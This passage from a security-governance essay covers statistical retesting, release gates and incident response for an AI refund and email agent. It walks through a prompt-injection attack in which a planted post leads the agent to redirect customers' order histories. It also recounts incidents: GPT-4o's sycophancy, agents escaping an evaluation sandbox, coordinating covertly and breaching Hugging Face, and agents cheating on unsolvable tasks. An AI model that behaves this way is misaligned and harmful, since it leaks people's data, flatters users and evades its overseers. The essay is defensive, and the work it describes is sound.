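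The suite also needs honest requests, because an agent that refused every refund would pass all 300 attack tests and still be useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* separates safe failure, in which the system doesn't finish the task but does no harm, from unsafe success, in which it finishes the task by breaking a rule. At the shop, an agent might reveal another customer's address while settling a genuine complaint. A test that records only whether the customer was satisfied would count that as a good result.

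### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that n independent attacks all fail. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 1 percent for 300 messages. Srivastava calculates that an owner needs 29 clean trials to bring the bound below 10 percent, 299 to bring it below 1 percent and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1 percent. After a token retest of 20 messages, the success rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

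Even a few successful attacks can raise the upper bound on the success rate quickly. Reynolds gives the invented example of a law firm that will accept defects in at most 3 percent of AI-drafted memos. One defect in 200 memos gives an upper bound of 2.35 percent, which the firm can accept. Two defects give 3.11 percent, and Reynolds calls that result unresolved because the true rate could be on either side of the limit. A release gate should also have an unresolved outcome, in addition to pass and fail, with a rule for collecting more data.

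Comparing two versions takes more attempts than setting a bound for one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of the old and new versions. The number of attempts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which raises a false alarm for 5 percent of unchanged systems. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

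| Old success rate | New success rate | Attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |

With 300 messages per version, the shop would have about an even chance of noticing a rise from 2 to 5 percent. Sending 585 messages to each version would cost only about $23, but it would be much harder to write 585 attacks that really differ from one another.

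*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends working out the statistical power before a test and comparing pass-or-fail results with a paired method, McNemar's test. The shop would send the same messages to both versions and look only at those with different outcomes. Suppose 6 of the 300 messages succeed against the old version and 15 against the new one, a borderline difference if the shop compares only the totals. If 4 messages worked on both, then 2 worked only on the old version and 11 only on the new. Two equally secure versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 percent of the time, so the paired results are better evidence than the totals that security has declined.

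To do this, the shop has to keep the result for every message. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions and made 32 comparisons across models and benchmarks. The overall score typically moved by 0.7 percentage points, while scores on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 6.8 points.

### False alarms across many checks

A retest usually covers more than one thing. The shop might check refunds, addresses, discount codes and so on, each in several languages. If it makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

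1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Investigating every alarm will waste a lot of a team's time, but a team that has learned to ignore alarms will eventually ignore a real one.

The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of checks. Each check must then meet a threshold of 0.25 percent, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5 percent. But the shop would need about 1,110 attempts per version instead of 585 to detect the same rise from 2 to 5 percent.

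The shop could instead wait for a second alarm, as with the daily checks on the provider's model, but repeat only the checks that raised the first one, using fresh messages. This also lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent, and on average only one of the 20 checks needs repeating. But if each run has 80 percent power, the shop would confirm a real decline only 64 percent of the time, so the second run should be larger.

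These corrections make sense for small shifts in a rate, but they shouldn't delay a response to a single serious event. If the agent sends a stranger's order history to the tester's inbox in one of 20 checks, that result is enough to show that it can leak data, without a significance test.

### Why attempts are seldom independent

All these formulas assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the attacks the shop cares about. But a tester often writes ten basic stories and has a program reword each one 30 times. If one version of a story fails to fool the agent, most of the others will probably fail too.

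Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. With groups of 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 messages give about as much information as 19 independent ones. If every attack fails, the upper bound is then 14 percent instead of 1 percent, no better than the token retest of 20 messages. The shop also can't estimate ρ in that case, so it can't use the results to check whether it has this problem.

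Repeating the same messages more times addresses a different problem, the randomness in the model's answers. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an agent that edited itself with its unedited version. With eight random starts per task, almost all of the variation between tasks was noise, so the researchers raised the number to 48. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between agents typically takes about 9 full runs of a test per agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

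But repeating the same tests can't replace adding different ones. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 attempts by models to improve the software around them. With that number, the smallest average change the study could reliably detect was about 6.4 points. It roughly estimates that even unlimited repeat runs would have lowered this only to about 5.9 points, because most of the variation was between the 27 attempts. The shop would similarly learn more from ten new stories than from another 300 rewordings of the old ones.

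Dependence between trials doesn't always affect the results much. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, found that agents break the assumption of independent trials more than human participants do, but correcting for this changed only 5.5 percent of 920 grades and left the ranking of the models the same. The safest course is to group the messages by story before the test and report the number of stories.

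### Attackers who adapt

A more basic problem is that attackers don't pick their messages at random. They keep the phrasing that nearly worked, drop the rest and try again. The 3/n figure bounds the average success rate for messages like those in the test, but an attacker needs only one message that works and can then send it a thousand times. Srivastava therefore treats results about misuse as applying only to the effort the testers made and the version they tested.

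It may help to treat a whole attempt to break the system as one trial. Suppose three independent teams each spend three days on the agent and all of them fail. Even if they sent thousands of messages, that counts as only three trials, so by the same formula, the chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as 63 percent.

So the formulas are most useful for regression tests, which check whether a new version handles the same attacks worse than the old one. For claims about real attackers, describing the testing effort is more honest than giving a percentage, for example "two experienced testers with access to the system prompt found no working attack in three days".

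### The case for limits outside the model

Some security specialists would say that this arithmetic is a reason to stop relying on the model's behaviour. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, argues in an advisory that a model can refuse to take an action that the system around it would have allowed. It recommends that testers simulate a model that cooperates with the attacker and confirm that the system still blocks the action. The advisory offers no data, but the argument is strong.

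Ordinary code in the refund tool enforces the shop's $50 limit. Testers can send requests for $50.00, $50.01, a negative amount and an amount in another currency straight to the tool, and a programmer can read the few lines that enforce the limit. They don't need 585 attempts, because the code returns the same result each time, and an attacker can't change that result with flattery or confusing wording. The test results also stay valid whenever the model changes.

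Srivastava's hypothetical refund agent shows the benefit of an independent check. Instructions hidden in retrieved notes led the agent to request an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials. The owner then added such a check on the server. The model was still as easy to fool, but blocking over-limit refunds no longer depended on the model resisting hidden instructions.

Srivastava's example still treats the evidence for that check as invalid after a major model change, although the claim is that the check works regardless of what the model does. If testers send requests directly to the tool, a new model shouldn't invalidate the result. A more capable model might try sequences that nobody tested, such as splitting one large refund into ten small ones. That is a reason to add a test, and perhaps a daily limit, but not to discard the old results.

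So the shop should make as many of its claims as it can depend on the code instead of the model. It can't do this for all of them, for two reasons. The first is that some harm stays within every limit the code sets. A fraudster who lies about a broken vase and gets a $30 refund hasn't exceeded any permission, so only the agent's judgement, or a person's, can stop that refund.

A change to the system can also leave its existing limits incomplete. SC Media describes a system that its owner tested six months ago and has since connected to three more document collections and two outside services. The test showed that the system respected access rights, but only for the documents and services it had then. Similarly, a limit on refunds does not restrict e-mail, so the owner has to write a new limit for each new tool and can forget to do so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that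 a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe objective. In the same way, a mail server that works correctly will still deliver a message containing a stolen address.

Limits outside the model therefore change what triggers a retest more than they remove the need for one. A new model calls for tests of its behaviour, while a new tool, permission or connection calls for tests of the limits and usually of the model's behaviour as well.

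### The shop's four changes

The table assumes that the changes happen in the order shown and that the shop has current results for the version before each change. "Direct tests" are requests that testers send to a tool without going through the model.

| Change | Claim affected | Tests reused | Tests rerun | New tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | At most about 1 percent of fraudulent refund requests succeed | Direct tests of the refund tool's limit and of its check on who owns the order | The 300 fraudulent messages on both versions, plus honest requests | A search for attacks that suit the new model | Product manager if results stay within limits set beforehand, otherwise the security lead |
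| Customers' posts | No outsider can plant instructions in the agent's sources | Direct tests of the refund tool | The same messages, with posts among the search results | Posts that contain hidden instructions | Security lead |
| $500 refund limit | Refund fraud costs more than it earns | Fraud results for the current version | Direct tests of the refund tool, at the new limit | More fraudulent messages, repeated small refunds, a staged fraud to time the alarm | Finance manager and security lead together |
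| E-mail | A fooled agent cannot send data to a third party | Direct tests of the refund amount only | Fraudulent messages, planted posts, the check on who owns the order | Every route for a leak, limits on recipients and data, forged senders, a full outside assessment | A director who did not ask for the feature |

The higher refund limit is the easiest of the four changes to misjudge, because the old results are still accurate but no longer support the claim. At $1 an attempt, fraud now pays if more than 0.2 percent of attempts succeed. To show that the rate is below 0.2 percent, the shop needs about 1,500 attempts with no successes, and it has 300. It could send another 1,200 varied messages, or keep the agent's own limit at $50 and have a person approve anything larger. Human approval is probably the better choice, because attackers adapt, which makes it hard to show that the rate is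 below 0.2 percent however many messages the shop sends.

The last column partly follows common practice. At CMS, a security officer signs a recommendation, which can range from release without further tests to a new permission to operate, and the system's business owner may have to formally accept the remaining risk. Srivastava is stricter when harm could be severe or irreversible, and requires that the person who approves the system be neither its business owner nor the person responsible for the tests. The shop can let a product manager approve a routine model upgrade, but the manager who promised customers an e-mail service should not decide alone whether that service is safe.

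Suppose the human testing takes 2 days for the model, 3 for the posts, 1 for the refund limit and 13 for e-mail. At the average price of a penetration test, those 19 days would cost about €36,500, compared with €100,000 for four full assessments. Most of that money would go to testing the e-mail change, which can do the most damage.

### Why e-mail needs more than the upgrade's tests

The shop could connect e-mail, run the same regression suite as for a model upgrade, and find that all 300 fraudulent requests fail. That result would be correct, but none of the requests arrive by e-mail, none are meant to make the agent send anything, and the testers count only refunds. The suite would therefore not detect an agent that e-mailed customers' addresses to anyone who asked.

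E-mail also undermines an earlier test result that looks reusable. Testers have confirmed that the refund tool checks whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer. But someone who sends an e-mail hasn't logged in, and senders can forge their addresses. If an engineer makes the tool trust the "From" address instead, anyone who knows a customer's address can pose as that customer. The code of the check may be the same as before, but it now wrongly assumes that the customer's identity has been verified.

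The shop also can't combine its old test of planted posts with a separate test of the mail software. Reynolds explains why two sound results don't necessarily establish a third. In one of his invented cases, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations in an application's drafts. But the application's search misses an important court ruling in 20 percent of cases, which neither study measured, so a fifth of the final memos are defective. In a similar real case, sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of fabrication because the tools searched trusted databases, but a later study found fabricated or false statements in more than 17 percent of answers from two leading products.

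At the shop, neither test would cover an agent that reads a planted post, looks up someone's orders and emails them out. Testers have to try that whole sequence on each of the four leak routes that the email connection opens.

Passing 2,995 varied attacks on each route would support a bound of 0.1 percent. Sending nearly 12,000 messages would cost about $240, but no team could write that many independent attacks. Because a leak also can't be undone, the shop should rely mainly on limits in the code. Restricting the agent to the address on the customer's own account helps, but a fraudster with a genuine account could still ask for a stranger's order history and receive it at their own registered address. The order lookup must therefore also refuse to return anyone else's data. Neither limit will protect customers much unless the shop can reliably establish who is writing.

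Testers can check both limits directly by requesting other customers' orders and by trying outside addresses in every field that can hold a recipient, including CC and BCC. After that, the outside team should attack the complete agent, since it may find a route that isn't on the shop's list.

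## How results feed engineering, governance and incident response

Suppose the outside team finds such a route. When the shop connected e-mail, it also let the agent correct misspelt e-mail addresses on customers' accounts. In the test copy of the shop, the testers publish a post about late parcels that contains a hidden instruction. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent reads the post, changes the address on that customer's account to one the testers control, and sends the order history there. The attack works without breaking either limit in the code, because the lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders and the mail software writes only to the address on the account.

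The attack works in 3 of 40 conversations. The finding improves security only after someone changes the system and checks the change. Aikido's survey showed that many companies delay the check.

### From detection to closure

| Step | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Detection | Model version, system prompt, filter settings, tools and permissions, the planted post, and logs of all 40 conversations |
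| Severity | High, because the shop can't recall a leaked order history |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for customer accounts, with a deadline |
| Fix | A new address takes effect only after the customer confirms it on the account page |
| Retest | The original attack, variations on it, and honest requests to correct an address |
| Regression test | An unconfirmed address change sent straight to the account tool, and the planted post in a set of full conversations |
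| Closure | The date the fix went live, and the tester who confirmed it |

The record of all 40 conversations matters because the attack usually fails. At a success rate of 7.5 percent, an engineer who tries it once has a 92.5 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten tries will all fail 46 percent of the time, and the engineer might then close the finding as a mistake.

The retest has the same problem. If the shop only added a line to the system prompt, it would need 39 clean runs to rule out the old success rate with 95 percent confidence. The confirmation page follows the advice in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) to put fixed rules around the model and block risky or irreversible actions unless the user approves them.

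A rate of 7.5 percent can justify a "high" rating. If 50 customers a day ask about late parcels and the agent reads the post each time, almost four order histories will leak every day.

Choosing an owner is hard because the account tool, the mail software and the search all did what their developers intended, so each team can reasonably say the fault lies elsewhere. One person has to be responsible for the whole finding, even if others do some of the work.

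Before closing it, the shop should also correct its record of claims. The claim that a fooled agent cannot send data to a third party now also depends on the agent being unable to change an address by itself. Anyone who later wants to remove the confirmation step to save customers a click can then see which claim depends on it.

### How Google connects its security teams

Large companies spread this work over several teams. Grzelak, Olive and Pande work at Google, and they describe four functions there:

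- Vulnerability management scans continuously for known weaknesses.
- Detection and response looks for attacks that have got past the defences, then contains them.
- Threat intelligence studies who the attackers are and what methods they use.
- Red teams attack Google's own systems and check whether the detection team notices.

All four pass their findings to remediation, which fixes the problems permanently. They also share findings with each other. Threat intelligence might learn of a new attack method and tell the red team, which tries it on Google's products. If it works, vulnerability management builds an automatic test for it, and the detection team decides what new alarms it needs. At the shop, the finding about addresses could lead to an alarm that goes off when many accounts change address in one night.

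Google says in a separate white paper that it sorts findings by class as well as by severity, and analyses what its critical assets depend on. Sorting by class is useful even for a small company. The shop's finding belongs to the class "the agent can alter something that a safeguard relies on", so the owner should look for other examples. If the agent can also edit the phone number that receives the shop's login codes, that is a second hole, which no tester has reported.

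Grzelak and colleagues give no measurements of how well this arrangement works. They also leave out risk assessment and risk management, so they don't explain who decides what to do when a team can't fix something in time. The shop needs someone to do each job, though not four separate teams, and the person who attacks the system shouldn't be the one who built it.

### Version records and release gates

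*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends keeping prompts under version control, as programmers do with code, and running an automatic evaluation with set pass marks after every change to the code, prompt or model version. The paper treats consistent results over several weeks as more trustworthy than a single test before release. Each version must still pass a test before release, because later monitoring can't protect customers who use a bad version on its first day.

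A gate must also ensure that the version going live is the one that passed. The shop could do this in four steps:

1. The build software lists the model's snapshot identifier, the system prompt, the filter settings, and the tools with their permissions.
2. It computes a fingerprint of that list.
3. The testing software attaches the fingerprint to its results.
4. The deployment software refuses any version whose fingerprint has no passing result.

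If a manager adds a sentence to the prompt after the test, the fingerprint no longer matches and the new version can't go live. The fingerprint should cover the complete instructions the model receives, because software often assembles them from several files. It can't cover changes the provider makes to the model without renaming it, which the shop has to catch with probes. Customers' posts change too often to include, so the shop should instead record who can write them.

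A gate like this will sometimes delay an urgent fix. If fraudsters are using a new trick on a Saturday night, nobody will wait three days for a full test. The shop therefore needs a fast route that runs only the direct tests and the 300 messages at first, then the remaining tests within a few days. Without one, engineers under pressure will bypass the gate, and they may keep doing so after the emergency.

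### Who may stop a release, and who may accept a risk

It makes sense to let many people stop the agent but only a few restart it. Suppose switching off e-mail for an hour costs the shop $200 in staff time but would prevent a serious leak costing $50,000. An employee who sees something odd should then switch it off even if the chance of a leak is only 0.5 percent, because the expected loss (0.005 × $50,000 = $250) is more than $200. Few people would do this if they had to ask a director first or expected trouble over a false alarm.

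OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that a new protocol will also specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, and approve their return to service. An internal group of safety leaders advises management, and a board committee oversees the company's safety and security practices.

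Sometimes the owner can't fix a finding before a deadline. Suppose the confirmation page will take six weeks to build and the Christmas season starts in one week. The shop could delay e-mail, or launch it without the ability to correct addresses, which would remove the problem at little cost. If the director insists on the full version, someone has to formally accept the risk. The record should state the finding, the reason for the delay, any temporary limits, who is accountable for any loss, and an end date.

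The end date matters because a small risk accumulates over time. If the chance of a leak is 2 percent a month, the total risk over three months is about 6 percent. If nobody reviews the decision for two years, the total is about 38 percent, which the director never agreed to. On the end date, the software should switch the feature off unless someone signs again. Srivastava's limit of 90 days for the most urgent risks would be a reasonable maximum.

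The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to pay for the fix, and shouldn't be the only one who benefits from an early launch. An organization could follow CMS and have the security lead sign a recommendation first, so that a director would have to overrule it in writing.

The shop should keep the test results, the configuration, the decision and any objections as long as it relies on them. Objections are easy to lose because reports usually include only the majority view and a final score. If a tester's doubt later turns out to be right, their original note may be the best guide to what went wrong.

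### Tracing an incident to its cause

An incident or a near miss should start a retest even if nobody has changed anything. Suppose the shop's mail software blocks 30 messages to outside addresses in one night. No data has leaked, but something fooled the agent 30 times, so the team can no longer support the claim that the agent ignores instructions in customers' posts. The team should contain the problem before investigating it, in this case by cutting off the agent's access to the posts, and should save the logs before repairing anything. The logs have to show which sources the agent read and which tools it called.

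Past results then help the team narrow down the cause. The team can rerun the attack on the last fully tested version. If the attack works there too, the testers missed it, and the team should add it to the tests. If it fails, a later change probably made it possible.

With a record of the 24 changes since that test, the team can search for the one that let the attack in by trying the attack on the middle version instead of checking every change. If the attack works, the change came earlier, and if it doesn't, the change came later. Each round halves the list, so five rounds are enough. An attack that succeeds 7.5 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of working at least once in 60 conversations. Five rounds of 60 conversations would cost the shop $6.

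This method requires old versions that still run, which is another reason to use snapshot identifiers. If an attack needs two changes to work, the search would identify only the later one, such as the e-mail connection, and the team might overlook the planted posts that made the attack possible.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nobody had attacked the model, but security teams, like OpenAI, must choose which to trust when favourable numbers conflict with a tester's unease.

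OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, they together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. The company calls this the wrong decision and doesn't name the people who made it.

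The A/B test was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure in such tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please people will probably get good ratings from them. The shop would make a similar mistake if it trained its agent on customer satisfaction scores and then used those scores to show that the agent handles refunds correctly.

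By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when measurements look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgement. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

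The shop could give testers a similar power by holding a release for three days when one of them puts a doubt in writing, so that somebody can design a test to settle it. The hold needs a time limit because some people will always feel uneasy about a new version. If nobody can produce an example in that time, the person responsible for the release can go ahead, and the doubt stays on record.

### Grok: changes that got around the review

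xAI's three problems with Grok in 2025, mentioned earlier, began in February, when an employee added a line to the system prompt that told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users found it, because xAI let them read the prompt, and that the company then removed it. An xAI executive, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a recent arrival from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

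In May, another change made Grok give a specific response on a political topic, even to users who had asked about something else. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had bypassed it, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, began publishing its prompts, and said it would set up a 24-hour monitoring team. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI didn't explain how an unauthorised person had gained access to the prompt or why nobody noticed at first.

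The July problem had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to other code had brought old instructions back into use. They affected Grok for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code and restructured the system.

The deployment software should enforce the review, because a review that employees can skip depends on everyone's goodwill. The July update also shows why reviewing edits to the prompt isn't enough. If other code decides which instructions to include, the model can receive different instructions without anyone editing the prompt. A fingerprint of the full text would have changed when the old instructions returned. Publishing the prompt helped in February, when outsiders checked it, but the instruction was already in use by then.

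### Tests that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but all of them could reach an internal service for installing software. They used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

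Most of the activity came from a new, highly persistent research model. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the shared service. To measure the models' full abilities, the company had tested them without many of the safeguards its products use. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation. Testing without safeguards is useful, as CSET suggests, but the tested system may be far more dangerous than the product and need stronger containment.

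An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but this finding didn't reach the people who later needed it. In early July, the agents' activity took the service down. The security team opened an incident, blocked a known route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. The leaders of this response didn't know how significant the message board was. OpenAI's timeline shows the agents back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The repair had closed one route, but the agents could still reach the service.

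Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams says OpenAI was negligent not to add monitoring once it knew agents were exploiting the service. OpenAI replies that it hadn't yet understood the wider implications, but accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

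Williams's criticism benefits from hindsight but seems fair, because OpenAI already monitored many of its other training runs. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors for the review using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI doesn't say in its summary who approved the restart in July. Since then, the company has required stricter isolation and has extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools.

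The test tasks were also part of the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't solve its task and has no accepted way to say so may look for a way to cheat. Evaluators should check that each task has a solution, or let the agent report that it found none.

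Anthropic disclosed a similar problem the same month. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. By the end of August, METR (2026) had completed an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. Such a scan is a sensible response to an accident at another company and doesn't require a full new assessment.

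The shop's test copy needs the same care on a smaller scale. Before the outside team starts, an engineer should list everything the copy can reach, then try to contact the live order database, the payment service and the open internet from inside it. The copy should have its own passwords and a mail server that stores every message instead of sending it. Otherwise a successful attack in the test could email real customers' data to a stranger. The engineer should repeat these checks before each round, because the test copy changes too.

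### What published cases leave out

These cases show how gates fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they became public when something went visibly wrong. When a company's tests stop a bad update, customers usually never hear of it. If companies prepared 100 dangerous updates in a year and their gates stopped 95, an outsider would see five failures and no successes, and might conclude that gates don't work. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, mentioned earlier, is one of the few cases in which the public learned that a test had stopped a release.

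Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. METR's investigation is the most independent source here, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that some of its judgements about drafting and redactions were affected by the concern that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

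METR's report did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. So it is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings or show that the new safeguards will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's remedies address the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

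### Do release gates become paperwork?

Sceptics say gates and sign-offs soon become forms that people fill in after deciding. The cases give them some support. OpenAI had an elaborate review process for GPT-4o and had validated its sandbox, and xAI had a review process for prompt changes, yet all three safeguards failed. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

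But each of these safeguards had a weakness. OpenAI's expert testers could voice a doubt about GPT-4o, but it didn't block the launch. At xAI, an employee could get around the review. The check on OpenAI's sandbox missed flaws in a service the agents could reach. More forms wouldn't have helped with any of these problems and might have made things worse by taking up reviewers' time. Giving testers the power to hold a release would directly address the first problem, and making the deployment software refuse unreviewed changes would directly address the second.

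The benefit of independence is harder to judge. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and choose their own criteria instead of checking those the company prefers. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These measures would reduce the pressure to approve a product, but an independent reviewer who saw the same good scores and vague doubts might still have approved GPT-4o's launch. Independence probably helps most when the evidence is clear and the person deciding has a reason to ignore it, as with the manager who has promised customers an e-mail service.

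The shop can check whether its release gate still stops flawed versions. If one release in ten had a serious flaw and the gate caught them all, 24 releases in a row would pass only about 8 percent of the time. A long run of passes is a reason to look more closely, although the releases may have been good. To test the gate, the security lead could submit a version with the address confirmation switched off and tell only one engineer, who stands ready to block it by hand if everyone else approves it.
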